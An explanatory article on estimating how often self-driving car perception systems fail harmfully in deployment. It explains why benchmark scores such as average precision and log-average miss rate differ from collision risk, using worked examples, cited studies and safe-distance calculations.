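# Measuring the reliability of autonomous perception: the probability of harmful failure in deployment

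## What does it mean to measure a perception system's reliability?

A self-driving car's perception system uses sensors and software to turn raw signals into a list of nearby objects, with a position and speed for each. Separate software, the planner, then chooses the car's path and speed from that list. Developers usually test perception on a benchmark, a fixed set of hand-labelled recorded scenes, and report an average score. Reliability, by contrast, is the probability that the system will do its job without failure in future use, under stated conditions. Where safety is at stake, the failures that count are those that can injure someone, and the measurement has to estimate how often they will happen on the roads where the car drives.

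### One pedestrian, from sensor to brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (all the numbers in this example are invented). A camera records an image, a lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and a radar returns an echo. Ten times a second, a detector, usually a neural network, turns these signals into a set of boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. A tracker then links the remaining boxes across frames, so that separate detections of the pedestrian become a single track with a path and a speed. The planner uses this track to predict where the pedestrian will go, and brakes if that path crosses the car's. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad,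 2026) describes the whole pipeline as a repeating loop in which the car acts and its sensors record the consequences.

The two basic perception errors here are misses (false negatives), where the system fails to report an object that is there, and false alarms (false positives), where it reports an object that is not there. Raising the confidence threshold removes some false alarms but adds some misses.

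Most misses do no damage. The car in the example would hit the pedestrian in about 2.9 seconds if both kept their present motion; this is its time to collision. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and firm braking, it needs about 18 metres to stop. The planner can receive the track up to a second and a half late, about fifteen frames after the pedestrian appears, and the car still stops in time, so missing the first three frames does not cause a collision. If the misses continue past the fifteenth frame, the car hits the pedestrian at a speed that depends on how late the detection comes.

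An encounter is an occasion on which the vehicle must respond to a road user to avoid a collision. A harmful failure is a perception error that leads to an injury or to a collision that could cause one. It can occur even if the system detected the person at first. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a real case in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then lost track of the person, and the car pulled over to the side of the road with the pedestrian trapped underneath. In a frame-by-frame count, an error like this would appear as a short run of missed detections around a stationary car.

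### From misclassification to harmful failure

The mathematics comes from protective systems, such as the software that shuts down an industrial plant when a pressure rises too far. Software of this kind waits for a "demand", an event that calls for its response, and engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes this probability, for the simple case of a fixed program that gives the same response to the same demand, as a sum over all possible demands x:

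PFD = Σ O(x) · P(x)

P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x. O(x) equals 1 if the system fails dangerously on x and 0 if it does not. If a system fails on only one of a million possible demands, but that demand makes up a tenth of its work, its probability of failure is a tenth.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, carried the idea over to neural networks that sort inputs into classes, and Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, built a larger safety argument on it. Their measure is the probability of misclassification per random input:

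λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here x is an input such as a camera image, I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of x in actual use. The integral replaces the sum because images vary continuously. λ is the long-run fraction of inputs the classifier gets wrong when they are drawn independently from Op.

For a perception system, the formula must measure harmful failure instead of misclassification. Its form stays the same, but both x and the indicator must be redefined. In the simplest cases, the type of error is enough to determine whether it is harmful. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a traffic light, where reading red as green is safety-critical but reading green as red only slows the car. Dong and colleagues accordingly hold that only safety-related misclassifications should enter the estimate. For an underwater inspection vehicle,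 they trace how a misclassified object leads, through the vehicle's other software, to the loss of a safe distance.

For pedestrians, the type of error is a poor guide to harm, since the same miss is harmless at 40 metres and may be fatal at 15. The indicator has to account for the car's speed, the distance, the planner's rules and the tyres' grip. The probability of harmful failure is therefore a property of a perception system in a particular vehicle. If an engineer reprograms the planner to brake later, the probability rises even though perception has not changed.

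The input x changes too. For collisions, the natural unit is the encounter, so x includes everything the sensors receive from its beginning to its end. A single image is too small a unit because the outcome depends on a whole sequence of frames. The definition of λ also treats successive inputs as independent, and consecutive frames of one pedestrian in one patch of shadow are not. Salako and Muhammad make a related choice for a safety monitor that allows or overrides the planner's proposal, counting one observation per monitor decision rather than one per camera or lidar sample.

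Some chance remains even then. The pedestrian may jump back, or freeze. A probability h(x), anywhere between 0 and 1, therefore replaces the yes-or-no indicator:

p = Σ h(x) · P(x)

In this sum, x is a kind of encounter, P(x) is the fraction of encounters in deployment that are of that kind, and h(x) is the chance that an encounter of that kind ends in a harmful failure. The total, p, is the probability of harmful failure, which is the chance that a random encounter the car meets in deployment ends in a harmful failure.

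Judging outcomes is harder here than it was for classification. A human label usually supplies the correct answer for an image, but judging harm often requires working out what would have happened if the system had acted differently. If Salako and Muhammad's monitor lets the car carry on and nothing else intervenes, the recording of the next few seconds shows whether that was right. If the monitor triggers the brakes, the recording shows only what happened after the car braked, and a safe ending does not prove that it needed to. Analysts must then simulate the drive without the braking, and the result depends on how they model the other road users. Road tests with a human safety driver raise the same difficulty for misses, because the driver takes over before a collision can occur.

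The whole estimate can depend on a few such judgements. The paper's illustrative log of 50,000 decisions contains two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones. Relabelling one missed intervention as correct would halve the estimated miss rate.

### Reliability and safety

Engineers distinguish reliability from safety. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues list them as separate attributes of a dependable system. Reliability covers any failure to deliver the required service, and safety covers harm. A detector that drops one frame in twenty may be unreliable by its specification and never hurt anyone, while one that fails once in ten years could hurt someone if it fails at a school crossing.

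Dong and colleagues note that a claim about safety-relevant failures needs the same statistical reasoning as a claim about failures in general; only the event being counted differs. Use of the term "reliability" varies, though. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use it for the probability that a safety-relevant component behaves correctly in a given situation, and reserve "performance" for scores such as recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds.

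What counts as harm is partly a matter of convention. Koopman and Widen compare standards including ISO 26262, on the functional safety of road vehicles, which restricts harm to people, and UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, which also covers damage to property, animals and the environment. Both define risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a single probability covering both bruises and deaths is an incomplete measure of risk. The usual solution is to give a separate probability for each class of severity. A definition of harm based on collisions also misses some losses. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later counted 74. Many robotaxi problems of this sort involve a car that has stopped because it could not handle the situation. A stopped car may block an ambulance even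 though it has avoided a crash, so a low probability of harmful failure supports a claim of safety but is not enough to establish it.

### Conditions and their frequencies

The factor P(x) requires knowing how often the car meets each driving condition. Developers specify an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and light for which they designed the system. An ODD might include city streets, day and night, dry or wet, but it does not include how much of the driving happens at night in the rain. The deployment distribution supplies those frequencies. Zhao therefore says an autonomous vehicle needs an ODD plus probabilities over scenarios, routes, weather, traffic and driver behaviour. Herd and colleagues' method divides the ODD into situations, such as combinations of rain, wind and time of day, estimates failure separately for each, and weights each estimate by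 how often its situation occurs.

The following figures, again invented, show the sum at work.

| Kind of encounter | Share of encounters | Harmful misses per million such encounters | Contribution per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 80% | 2 | 1.6 |
| Night, dry | 18% | 30 | 5.4 |
| Night, rain | 2% | 150 | 3.0 |
| All | 100% | | 10.0 |

The total is 10 in a million. Rainy nights account for 2% of the encounters and 30% of the harm. If another operator ran the same cars within the same ODD, but mostly in the evening, so that the shares became 30%, 60% and 10%, the total would rise to about 34 in a million. The probability of harmful failure would more than triple, even though the software and the permitted conditions were identical.

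Software engineers worked out this approach long before neural networks drove cars. They call the deployment distribution the operational profile, which *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines as the specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. Nobody can test every combination of inputs to a serious program, so Musa and Ackerman choose test cases in proportion to the profile, record the running time between failures, and test until the failure rate meets its target with the desired confidence. In their worked example, after 98 failures and repairs in 11 hours of processor time, they put the current failure rate at no more than 1.467 per hour with 95% confidence. This figure is a confidence bound, a limit that the true value stays below with a stated level of confidence. The release target was 0.05 per hour, so testing had to continue.

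*Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes a profile as a quantitative description of how people will use a system, which developers can also use to decide where to focus their effort. A simple example, in slides from Musa (1999), is the profile for a telephone service. It begins with answered voice calls to customers without a pager (probability 0.18), the same calls unanswered (0.17) and fax calls (0.15), which together make up half of all use.

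Frequencies matter because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Similarly, the number of scenes in which a pedestrian detector fails gives little idea of the danger without the frequency of each scene.

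Testers looking for faults favour hard and suspicious cases. For measuring reliability, however, *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) requires a random process that produces test cases with the probabilities they would have in actual use. If the cases are also drawn independently, the software stays fixed and every outcome is judged correctly, the observed proportion of failures directly estimates the failure probability p. Road testing rarely meets all of these conditions.

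### Per frame, per encounter, per hour, per mile

A protective system that waits for rare demands has a natural measure in failures per demand, and a system that runs all the time has one in failures per hour. A car's perception runs all the time, but the misses that injure people happen in encounters. The two measures meet in a multiplication. Take a car that has 2 conflict encounters an hour and a harmful-miss probability of 1 in 100,000 per encounter, as in the table. Its failure rate is

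2 × 0.00001 = 0.00002 per hour,

or one collision in 50,000 hours of driving. This inverse of the rate is the mean time between failures (MTBF). It is an average, and no car is safe until its hours run out: if failures arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the first 10,000 hours is about 18%. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, covers 10,000 hours daily and would have a collision every five days on average.

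The total failure rate should include a separate term for false alarms, because many of them occur outside any encounter. The car may brake sharply on a clear road for an object that does not exist, and the vehicle behind may hit it. If that happens once in 200,000 hours, the total failure rate rises to 0.000025 per hour and the MTBF falls to 40,000 hours. A per-encounter failure rate would not reflect this change.

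A collision rate per mile also depends on speed. At an average of 20 miles per hour, the original 50,000 hours come to a million miles, so the system causes one collision per million miles. On a motorway, with one encounter every ten hours, an average of 60 miles per hour and the same 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful miss per encounter, the same system causes one collision per 60 million miles. The rate is sixty times lower only because the road is different, so comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that the motorway car perceives sixty times better. Rates per hour can mislead in the same way. Musa and Ackerman could treat running time as a fair measure of the stress on a program only if its inputs followed the operational profile, and an hour on empty roads at dawn is not equivalent to an hour outside a school. Zhao adds that neighbouring miles share routes, weather and traffic,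 so a million miles can provide much less evidence than a million independent trials.

Per-frame figures are the hardest to convert. At ten frames a second, 0.00002 collisions an hour is about one per 1.8 billion frames, but this is not the rate at which the detector misses people. Suppose it misses a visible pedestrian in 1% of frames, and a collision follows only if it misses the same pedestrian fifteen times in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of that would be 0.01¹⁵, or 1 in 10³⁰, and such a collision would almost never happen. If the detector instead missed one pedestrian in a hundred in every frame and never missed the others, the chance would be 1 in 100. Both detectors have the same per-frame miss rate, and the example's 1 in 100,000 lies between their chances of a collision. Which one a real detector resembles depends on how its misses cluster, which the per-frame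 rate does not measure.

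## Why does a benchmark score not give the probability of harm?

Most published figures for perception are per-frame rates like these, and a benchmark condenses them further into one score for a whole set of labelled images. Average precision is a common score for detectors of all kinds of objects, and the log-average miss rate is the usual score for pedestrian detectors.

### From boxes to a score

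Both calculations start by matching the detector's boxes to the boxes that human annotators have drawn around each pedestrian in the test images. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a detected box is the right size but sits a third of its width to one side, the two boxes share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds, so their IoU is 0.5. Eurocity Persons, a benchmark of street scenes from European cities, counts a detection as correct if its IoU with a labelled pedestrian exceeds 0.5. If several boxes qualify for the same pedestrian, only the one with the highest confidence counts as correct, and the others count as false alarms. A pedestrian with no matching box counts as a miss.

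The limits for counting a detection as correct differ between benchmarks. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians. nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, uses the distance on the ground between the centres of the predicted and labelled boxes. Its standard protocol, which *RLG-TPV* (2026) follows, averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

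The numbers of misses and false alarms depend on the confidence threshold, so the evaluation counts both at every threshold. Each threshold gives a recall, the share of labelled objects that the detector found, and a precision, the share of its boxes that were correct. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes, which in order of falling confidence are correct, correct, false, correct and false. Keeping the top two boxes gives a recall of 50% and a precision of 100%. Keeping four gives 75% for both. No threshold finds the fourth pedestrian. KITTI reads the precision at 40 evenly spaced levels of recall, which here means 20 levels at 1, ten at 0.75 and ten at 0:

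AP = (20 × 1 + 10 × 0.75 + 10 × 0) / 40 = 0.69

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision over all object classes. nuScenes also has the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Half of it is mAP, and the other half measures how accurate the matched boxes are in position, size, heading, speed and other attributes.

The log-average miss rate replaces precision with the number of false alarms per image. The evaluator picks nine reference values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 false alarm per image. For each value f, the evaluator finds the threshold c(f) that comes closest without exceeding it, and reads off the miss rate m there. The score is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates:

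LAMR = exp( (1/9) Σ log m(c(f)) )

If there were two reference points instead of nine, a detector that misses 20% of pedestrians at the strict end and 5% at the lenient end would score √(0.20 × 0.05) = 10%. *CityPersons* (2017), which introduced another European pedestrian benchmark, adopted this procedure from the older Caltech benchmark, and *Strip-Fusion* (2026) still follows it as standard practice.

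Scores with the same name may not be comparable across papers. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys that found more than ten ways to calculate mAP.

### Current scores

The leading car detector on KITTI has an AP of 98.06% at "moderate" difficulty, which the benchmark uses to rank entries. The hundredth-ranked method has 94.75%, so the test barely separates good detectors any more. Pedestrians are harder to detect. In KITTI's bird's-eye-view test, which scores positions on the ground, the real-time lidar detector in *TriBand-BEV* (2026) reaches 52.7% for pedestrians, a good result for its type but not the record.

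*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists nuScenes mAPs of 55.0% for a strong camera detector, 65.5% for a lidar detector and up to 72.1% for systems that combine the two. *Control Your Queries* (2026) reports 61.6% on the nuScenes test set for cameras with radar. For pedestrians alone, the best log-average miss rates on Eurocity Persons' *Detection benchmark*, which is now closed, are 4.2% by day and 6.6% by night, both from a March 2020 entry.

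Newer benchmarks grade the planned path instead of the boxes. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best methods exceed 90 points on one of these, NAVSIM-v1. Every test in NAVSIM-v1 starts from a position that a skilled driver had reached. A leading model scores only 46.3 on the hard part of NAVSIM-v1's successor, which also starts the car from disturbed positions and is scored somewhat differently.

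A benchmark score of 4.2% is not the chance of hitting a pedestrian in an encounter, which would make the car too dangerous to put on the road. The score differs from the probability of harmful failure because of the mix of test images, the equal weight given to all objects, the averaging over thresholds and the unit of counting.

### The mix of test images

The probability of harmful failure weights each kind of encounter by its frequency in deployment, whereas a benchmark score weights it by its frequency in the test set, which depends on where and when the recording car was driven. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) traces Caltech's images to 137 videos from the Los Angeles area and those of CityPersons to 27 cities in Germany, France and Switzerland, while NightOwls contains only night scenes. *Strip-Fusion* reports that the standard test set of KAIST,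 which pairs ordinary and thermal images, has 1,455 daytime and 797 night-time images. Night-time images therefore make up 35% of the test set, which may differ from the share of night driving in any given fleet.

The mix of pedestrians seen by day and by night can determine which detector has the lower overall miss rate. This is true, for example, if detector A misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% by night, while detector B misses 3% by day and 5% by night.

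| Share of cases at night | A misses | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| 35% | 7.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 4.0% |

A misses fewer pedestrians than B overall only when less than about 12% of the data is from night. A developer who chose A on a mostly daytime benchmark and deployed it in an evening taxi service would have more than twice as many misses as with B. The final standings of Eurocity Persons include a mild real example, in which one entry has a lower miss rate than another in the day (5.5% against 5.6%) but a higher one at night (9.0% against 7.1%).

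When a benchmark publishes separate results for day and night, an operator can reweight them by its own proportions of day and night driving. Reweighting does not work for conditions that are absent or rare in the test set, including dangerous moments. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, point out that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, with very few abrupt crossings or near-collisions, so an average over it can hide poor performance in those cases.

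A benchmark's test images may also overlap with the detector's training data. In *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection*, Shahbaz and Agarwal (2026) found that 44 of the 50 test frames in a competition were also in the released training and validation data, with their labels. Extra training on the shared frames raised their detector's mAP from 0.85 to 0.89, and pasting in the released labels raised it to 0.99, but neither step would have improved detection on the road.

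### Every object counts alike

Missing a pedestrian on a distant pavement lowers a benchmark score as much as missing one who is ten metres ahead in the car's lane. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises both mAP and NDS for this, and several groups have proposed scores that weight errors by their danger.

An experiment with a braking controller suggests that much of a scene is irrelevant to the next decision. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first ran a low-resolution detector. They then worked out where an imaginary extra object would make the controller brake harder, and ran a sharper detector only on those regions and around the objects that had already caused braking. In 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, the controller chose the same action with about a quarter of the pixels as it did with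 the sharper detector on the whole image. Errors in the remaining pixels would have lowered a benchmark score but rarely changed what the car did.

Benchmarks also leave some pedestrians out. The main ranking on CityPersons uses a "reasonable" subset, limited to people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. This may exclude someone stepping out between parked cars. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues) compares published detectors. The best had a log-average miss rate of 8.7% on the reasonable subset and 32.6% on heavily hidden pedestrians. The preprint is dated November 2025, but the work was presented in July 2022, so its detectors are those of 2022.

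To sort the errors, they used images in which annotators had marked every pixel and divided the 2,549 labelled pedestrians in the CityPersons validation set into five groups. Three groups contain people hidden by objects, by other people or by both. The other two contain clearly visible people, with those at least 190 pixels tall in the foreground group and the rest in the background group. This height corresponds to a distance of 22 metres, in which a car at 30 km/h can make an emergency stop on a slippery road, including reaction time and a margin. Only 348 pedestrians, about one in seven, are in the foreground group.

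False alarms fall into three groups. Some boxes are on a real pedestrian but are the wrong size, and others are near a pedestrian but badly placed. The rest are "ghost detections", which don't correspond to any pedestrian and disrupt driving the most.

The filtered log-average miss rate is the ordinary formula applied to one group of pedestrians at a time. A second version also changes the false-alarm axis, so that the nine reference points count only ghosts. Feifel and colleagues trained four detector designs eleven times each, and the averages were:

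| Design | Reasonable subset | Foreground | Foreground, counting only ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

The ordinary score and the filtered scores rank the same design first, but the ordinary score is misleading below first place. When only foreground pedestrians and ghosts count, the design in second place drops to last and the one in last place rises to second. The design that rises has a 95% interval of 1.2% to 2.5%, so it is hard to tell from the winner, whose interval is 1.2% to 2.0%. The ordinary ranking exactly matches the order for background pedestrians, because the ordinary score mostly measures how well a detector finds small, distant people.

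### Many thresholds, one car

A car uses one confidence threshold at a time, so only the miss rate at that threshold applies to it. The log-average miss rate averages the miss rates at nine settings, some of which no car could use. At ten frames a second, a setting that allows one false alarm per image produces ten a second, and even the strictest setting produces one every ten seconds. A tracker would remove many of these false alarms, but the score doesn't account for that.

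Feifel and colleagues therefore looked for the threshold a careful engineer might choose. For each detector, they found the highest threshold that kept the foreground miss rate at its minimum. They call this an upper bound because a higher threshold would miss more foreground pedestrians, while a lower one would add false alarms without finding any more of them. At these thresholds, 37 of the 44 detectors found all 348 foreground pedestrians, and the other seven missed at most one each.

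This required accepting many ghosts. Even the detector with the fewest produced 0.48 per image, or about five a second at ten frames a second, before any tracking. That detector's design had the worst ordinary score. Across the 44 detectors, neither the ordinary score nor the filtered ones indicated how many ghosts a detector would need. The curves of miss rate against false alarms were close together in the middle, where most of the nine reference points lie, and farther apart at the ends.

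The clean results for foreground pedestrians are weaker than they look. The group used the same images to choose each threshold, to choose the training stage at which to freeze each detector, and to make the final count. The sample is also so small that a detector that misses one foreground pedestrian in a thousand would have a 71% chance of finding all 348, if the misses were independent.

A simpler way to avoid averaging is to report the miss rate at fixed thresholds. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) does this at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, separately for different groups of pedestrians.

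### Frames are not encounters

The danger comes from long runs of missed detections, but a benchmark counts boxes in single frames. The CityPersons test cannot detect such runs because it uses separate images. nuScenes records sequences, but mAP pools their frames, so the score doesn't show whether misses were consecutive. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 samples from only 150 scenes, about 40 from each, so it contains far fewer than 6,019 independent situations.

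Tracking can bridge a missed frame, but it can also turn small errors into a collision. Liao and colleagues describe a detector that reports an object slightly too close in two successive frames. Both errors are on the safe side, but the tracker calculates the wrong speed from the two positions, and the car collides a moment later. A benchmark would count both detections as correct if the boxes were within its matching limit.

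### How well scores predict driving

Benchmarks remain useful for developing detectors. Every detector faces the same images, so differences in score do not come from differences in traffic. Benchmarks can also reveal small improvements. Reducing the miss rate from 5% to 4% means about 100 fewer misses among 10,000 pedestrians, while confirming an improvement in a collision risk of 1 in 100,000 would take millions of encounters. Benchmarks are also quick to run. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023), computing a detector's scores took about four minutes, compared with three days to test it by driving in a simulator.

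Their study is the most direct check of whether ordinary benchmark scores predict driving performance. They trained eight lidar detector designs, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and tested the 16 saved detectors in the same simulated car, with the same tracker, planner and controls. Each version drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense city traffic in CARLA, a driving simulator. The "driving score" combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Correlations are given without their signs, so a value of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the benchmark score and the outcome.

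| Measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |

Ordinary scores did well, even better than the measure in the last row, which compares the planner's path with the one it would have produced with perfect perception. Weighting objects by their closeness raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.955.

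Some features of the experiment favoured the benchmark scores. The group computed them from recordings of the same test drives, so the test images matched the deployment distribution, unlike those in an ordinary benchmark. Including half-trained detectors probably widened the range of quality, which makes a correlation easier to find. With 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.90 also has a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.97, too wide to distinguish NDS from average precision. Schreier and colleagues caution that they used only one planner.

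In another simulation study, *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report lower correlations with the collision rate, 0.699 for mAP and 0.806 for NDS. A safety-weighted version of NDS reached 0.925. They also retrained a combined perception and planning model to cover the near side of each object more carefully. Its NDS fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, while its collision rate fell by 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%. These collisions were counted when a planned path crossed recorded traffic, so the other road users could not react.

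For systems that turn sensor data directly into a driving plan, the distance between their plan and an expert's is a much poorer predictor of how well they drive. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, showed that two models with identical errors can drive very differently. Aich and colleagues tested 82 such models in CARLA. Two error measures that had looked promising in the earlier work had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score, and giving more weight to situations where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. One reason is that wrong merges to the left and right can be equally far from the expert's path even when only one of them hits a car. Detection scores at least measure whether the planner receives the information that the other car is there.

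Even a strong correlation only ranks detectors. To get a collision rate from a score, one also needs to know how many collisions each point is worth, and Liao and colleagues show how much then rests on assumptions. They estimate what roadside sensors would do for an intersection where automated and human-driven cars have 5.48 collisions a year. The sensors raise a safety-weighted mAP by 7.5 points. Assuming a correlation of −0.8, a typical spread of 5 points in the score and a spread of √5.48 in the number of collisions, they calculate

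0.8 × (√5.48 / 5) × 7.5 = 2.81

fewer collisions a year. But √5.48 is the random variation to expect in one year's count at one intersection. It does not measure how much collisions differ between better and worse detectors, which is what the formula needs. The same calculation removes every collision if the intersection starts with 1.44 a year, and gives a negative number if it starts with fewer. The group acknowledges that the estimate rests on strong assumptions and calls for closed-loop simulation and long-term field studies.

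## Which detection errors can cause harm?

Estimating a collision rate from a detector's errors requires separating the errors that could hurt someone from the rest. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) provides definitions for this, starting with the direction of the error. Some errors make a situation look safer than it is, because the system misses an object or reports it as farther away or faster than it is. Others, such as a false alarm or a car reported as too close or too slow, make the situation look more dangerous.

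An error is safety-relevant if and only if it changes the planner's safety decision, either by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or by preventing a necessary one. A false alarm in a neighbouring lane, for example, is not safety-relevant if it has no effect on the planner. A safety-relevant error is severe if it can cause a collision rated S2 or S3 on ISO 26262's severity scale, which runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal). As a rough threshold, the group rates a collision S2 or S3 if the road users' speeds differ by more than 30 km/h on impact.

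Whether a detection error causes harm also depends on the traffic situation. Missing the car in front has no consequences if that car is pulling away. Oboril and colleagues call a situation potentially dangerous if a perception error in it will cause a collision, and their collision-rate model combines the frequency of such situations with the frequency of errors.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a sensing error should not count as a failure if the car can still follow its safety rules. That is reasonable when measuring harm, but developers still have a reason to record harmless errors, since the same weakness could cause a crash when an object is closer.

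### The safe-distance test

Applying these definitions requires a rule for when the planner should brake. Oboril and colleagues use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). One of its rules is that a car must stay far enough behind the car in front to stop in time if that car suddenly brakes hard.

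Let the rear car drive at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. During a response time ρ, the rear car may still be accelerating, at a rate of at most a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The model assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one. The gap is then smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so it is enough to compare the two stopping distances.

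Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. These values are invented, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the real ones. The safe distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

An error is dangerous under the distance test if the object's reported distance is greater than the safe distance but its real distance is smaller. A missed object counts as infinitely far away. An error causes needless braking if the reported distance is smaller than the safe distance but the real distance is greater.

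| Real distance | Reported distance | Planner's judgement | Safety-relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 45 m | Safe (wrong) | Yes, the car fails to brake |
| 35 m | Not reported | Safe (wrong) | Yes, the car fails to brake |
| 35 m | 25 m | Unsafe (right) | No |
| 60 m | 90 m | Safe (right) | No |
| 45 m | 35 m | Unsafe (wrong) | Yes, the car brakes needlessly |

A 10-metre error is dangerous in the first row, while a 30-metre error in the fourth row is harmless. Errors in speed also matter, because they change the safe distance. If the front car is standing still, the last term of the formula disappears and the safe distance rises to 65.4 metres. If a system correctly places this car 50 metres away but reports its speed as 72 km/h, the planner would calculate that the gap is larger than the safe distance. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*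 (2021) therefore concludes that no universal threshold can separate safe from critical errors in speed and position.

The result also depends on the chosen parameters. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the safe distance falls to 22 metres and the error in the first row no longer counts. A higher value of B makes the rule safer but the driving more timid. At the extreme, the car treats every vehicle ahead as stationary.

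Some other methods count every object within a circle around the car as relevant. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) finds such circles unsuitable for motorways, where the distance at which an object becomes relevant varies with the scenario. Its own method is deliberately cautious, labelling some harmless objects as relevant to avoid overlooking dangerous ones. An estimate of harm based on such labels is more likely to be too high than too low.

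### How long a miss lasts

The distance test applies to a single moment, but the planner can correct a bad decision in a later frame. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves this out because it treats every frame as a new situation. One miss lasting 500 frames gives the same error rate as 100 misses of five frames each, although a tracker might bridge all the short ones.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, include duration in their definition of a dangerous error. Their "hazardous misperception pattern" has two parts. The first is a driving scenario in which a particular wrong action would cause a crash, such as turning left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. The second is the set of error sequences that would make the car take that action. In the left-turn scenario, the system might miss the oncoming vehicle, or misjudge its position or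 speed, for enough frames that the car turns. They build these sequences from conditions on single frames, such as "a miss within 20 metres", which testers can count in ordinary labelled data.

In the group's worked example, an automated car travelling at 40 km/h approaches a stopped car and begins to brake gently about 35 metres away. It uses PointPillars, a lidar detector, at ten frames a second, and its tracker drops an object after nine missed frames in a row. With no obstacle tracked, the planner may stop braking and accelerate. Using calculations and simulation, the group found that the worst place for this to happen is 19.65 metres from the stopped car. If the automated car accelerates there for 0.48 seconds, emergency braking can no longer prevent a crash. This takes five frames, so a crash requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames.

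The probability depends on how the misses are related, as it did for the pedestrian missed fifteen times in a row. Here it also depends on whether the misses must be consecutive. The table assumes that the detector misses the stopped car in 10% of frames.

| Relation between frames | Pattern | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 14 misses in a row | 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| Independent | Any 14 misses in 55 frames | About 8 in 10,000 |
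| Fully dependent (all missed or none) | Either pattern | 1 in 10 |

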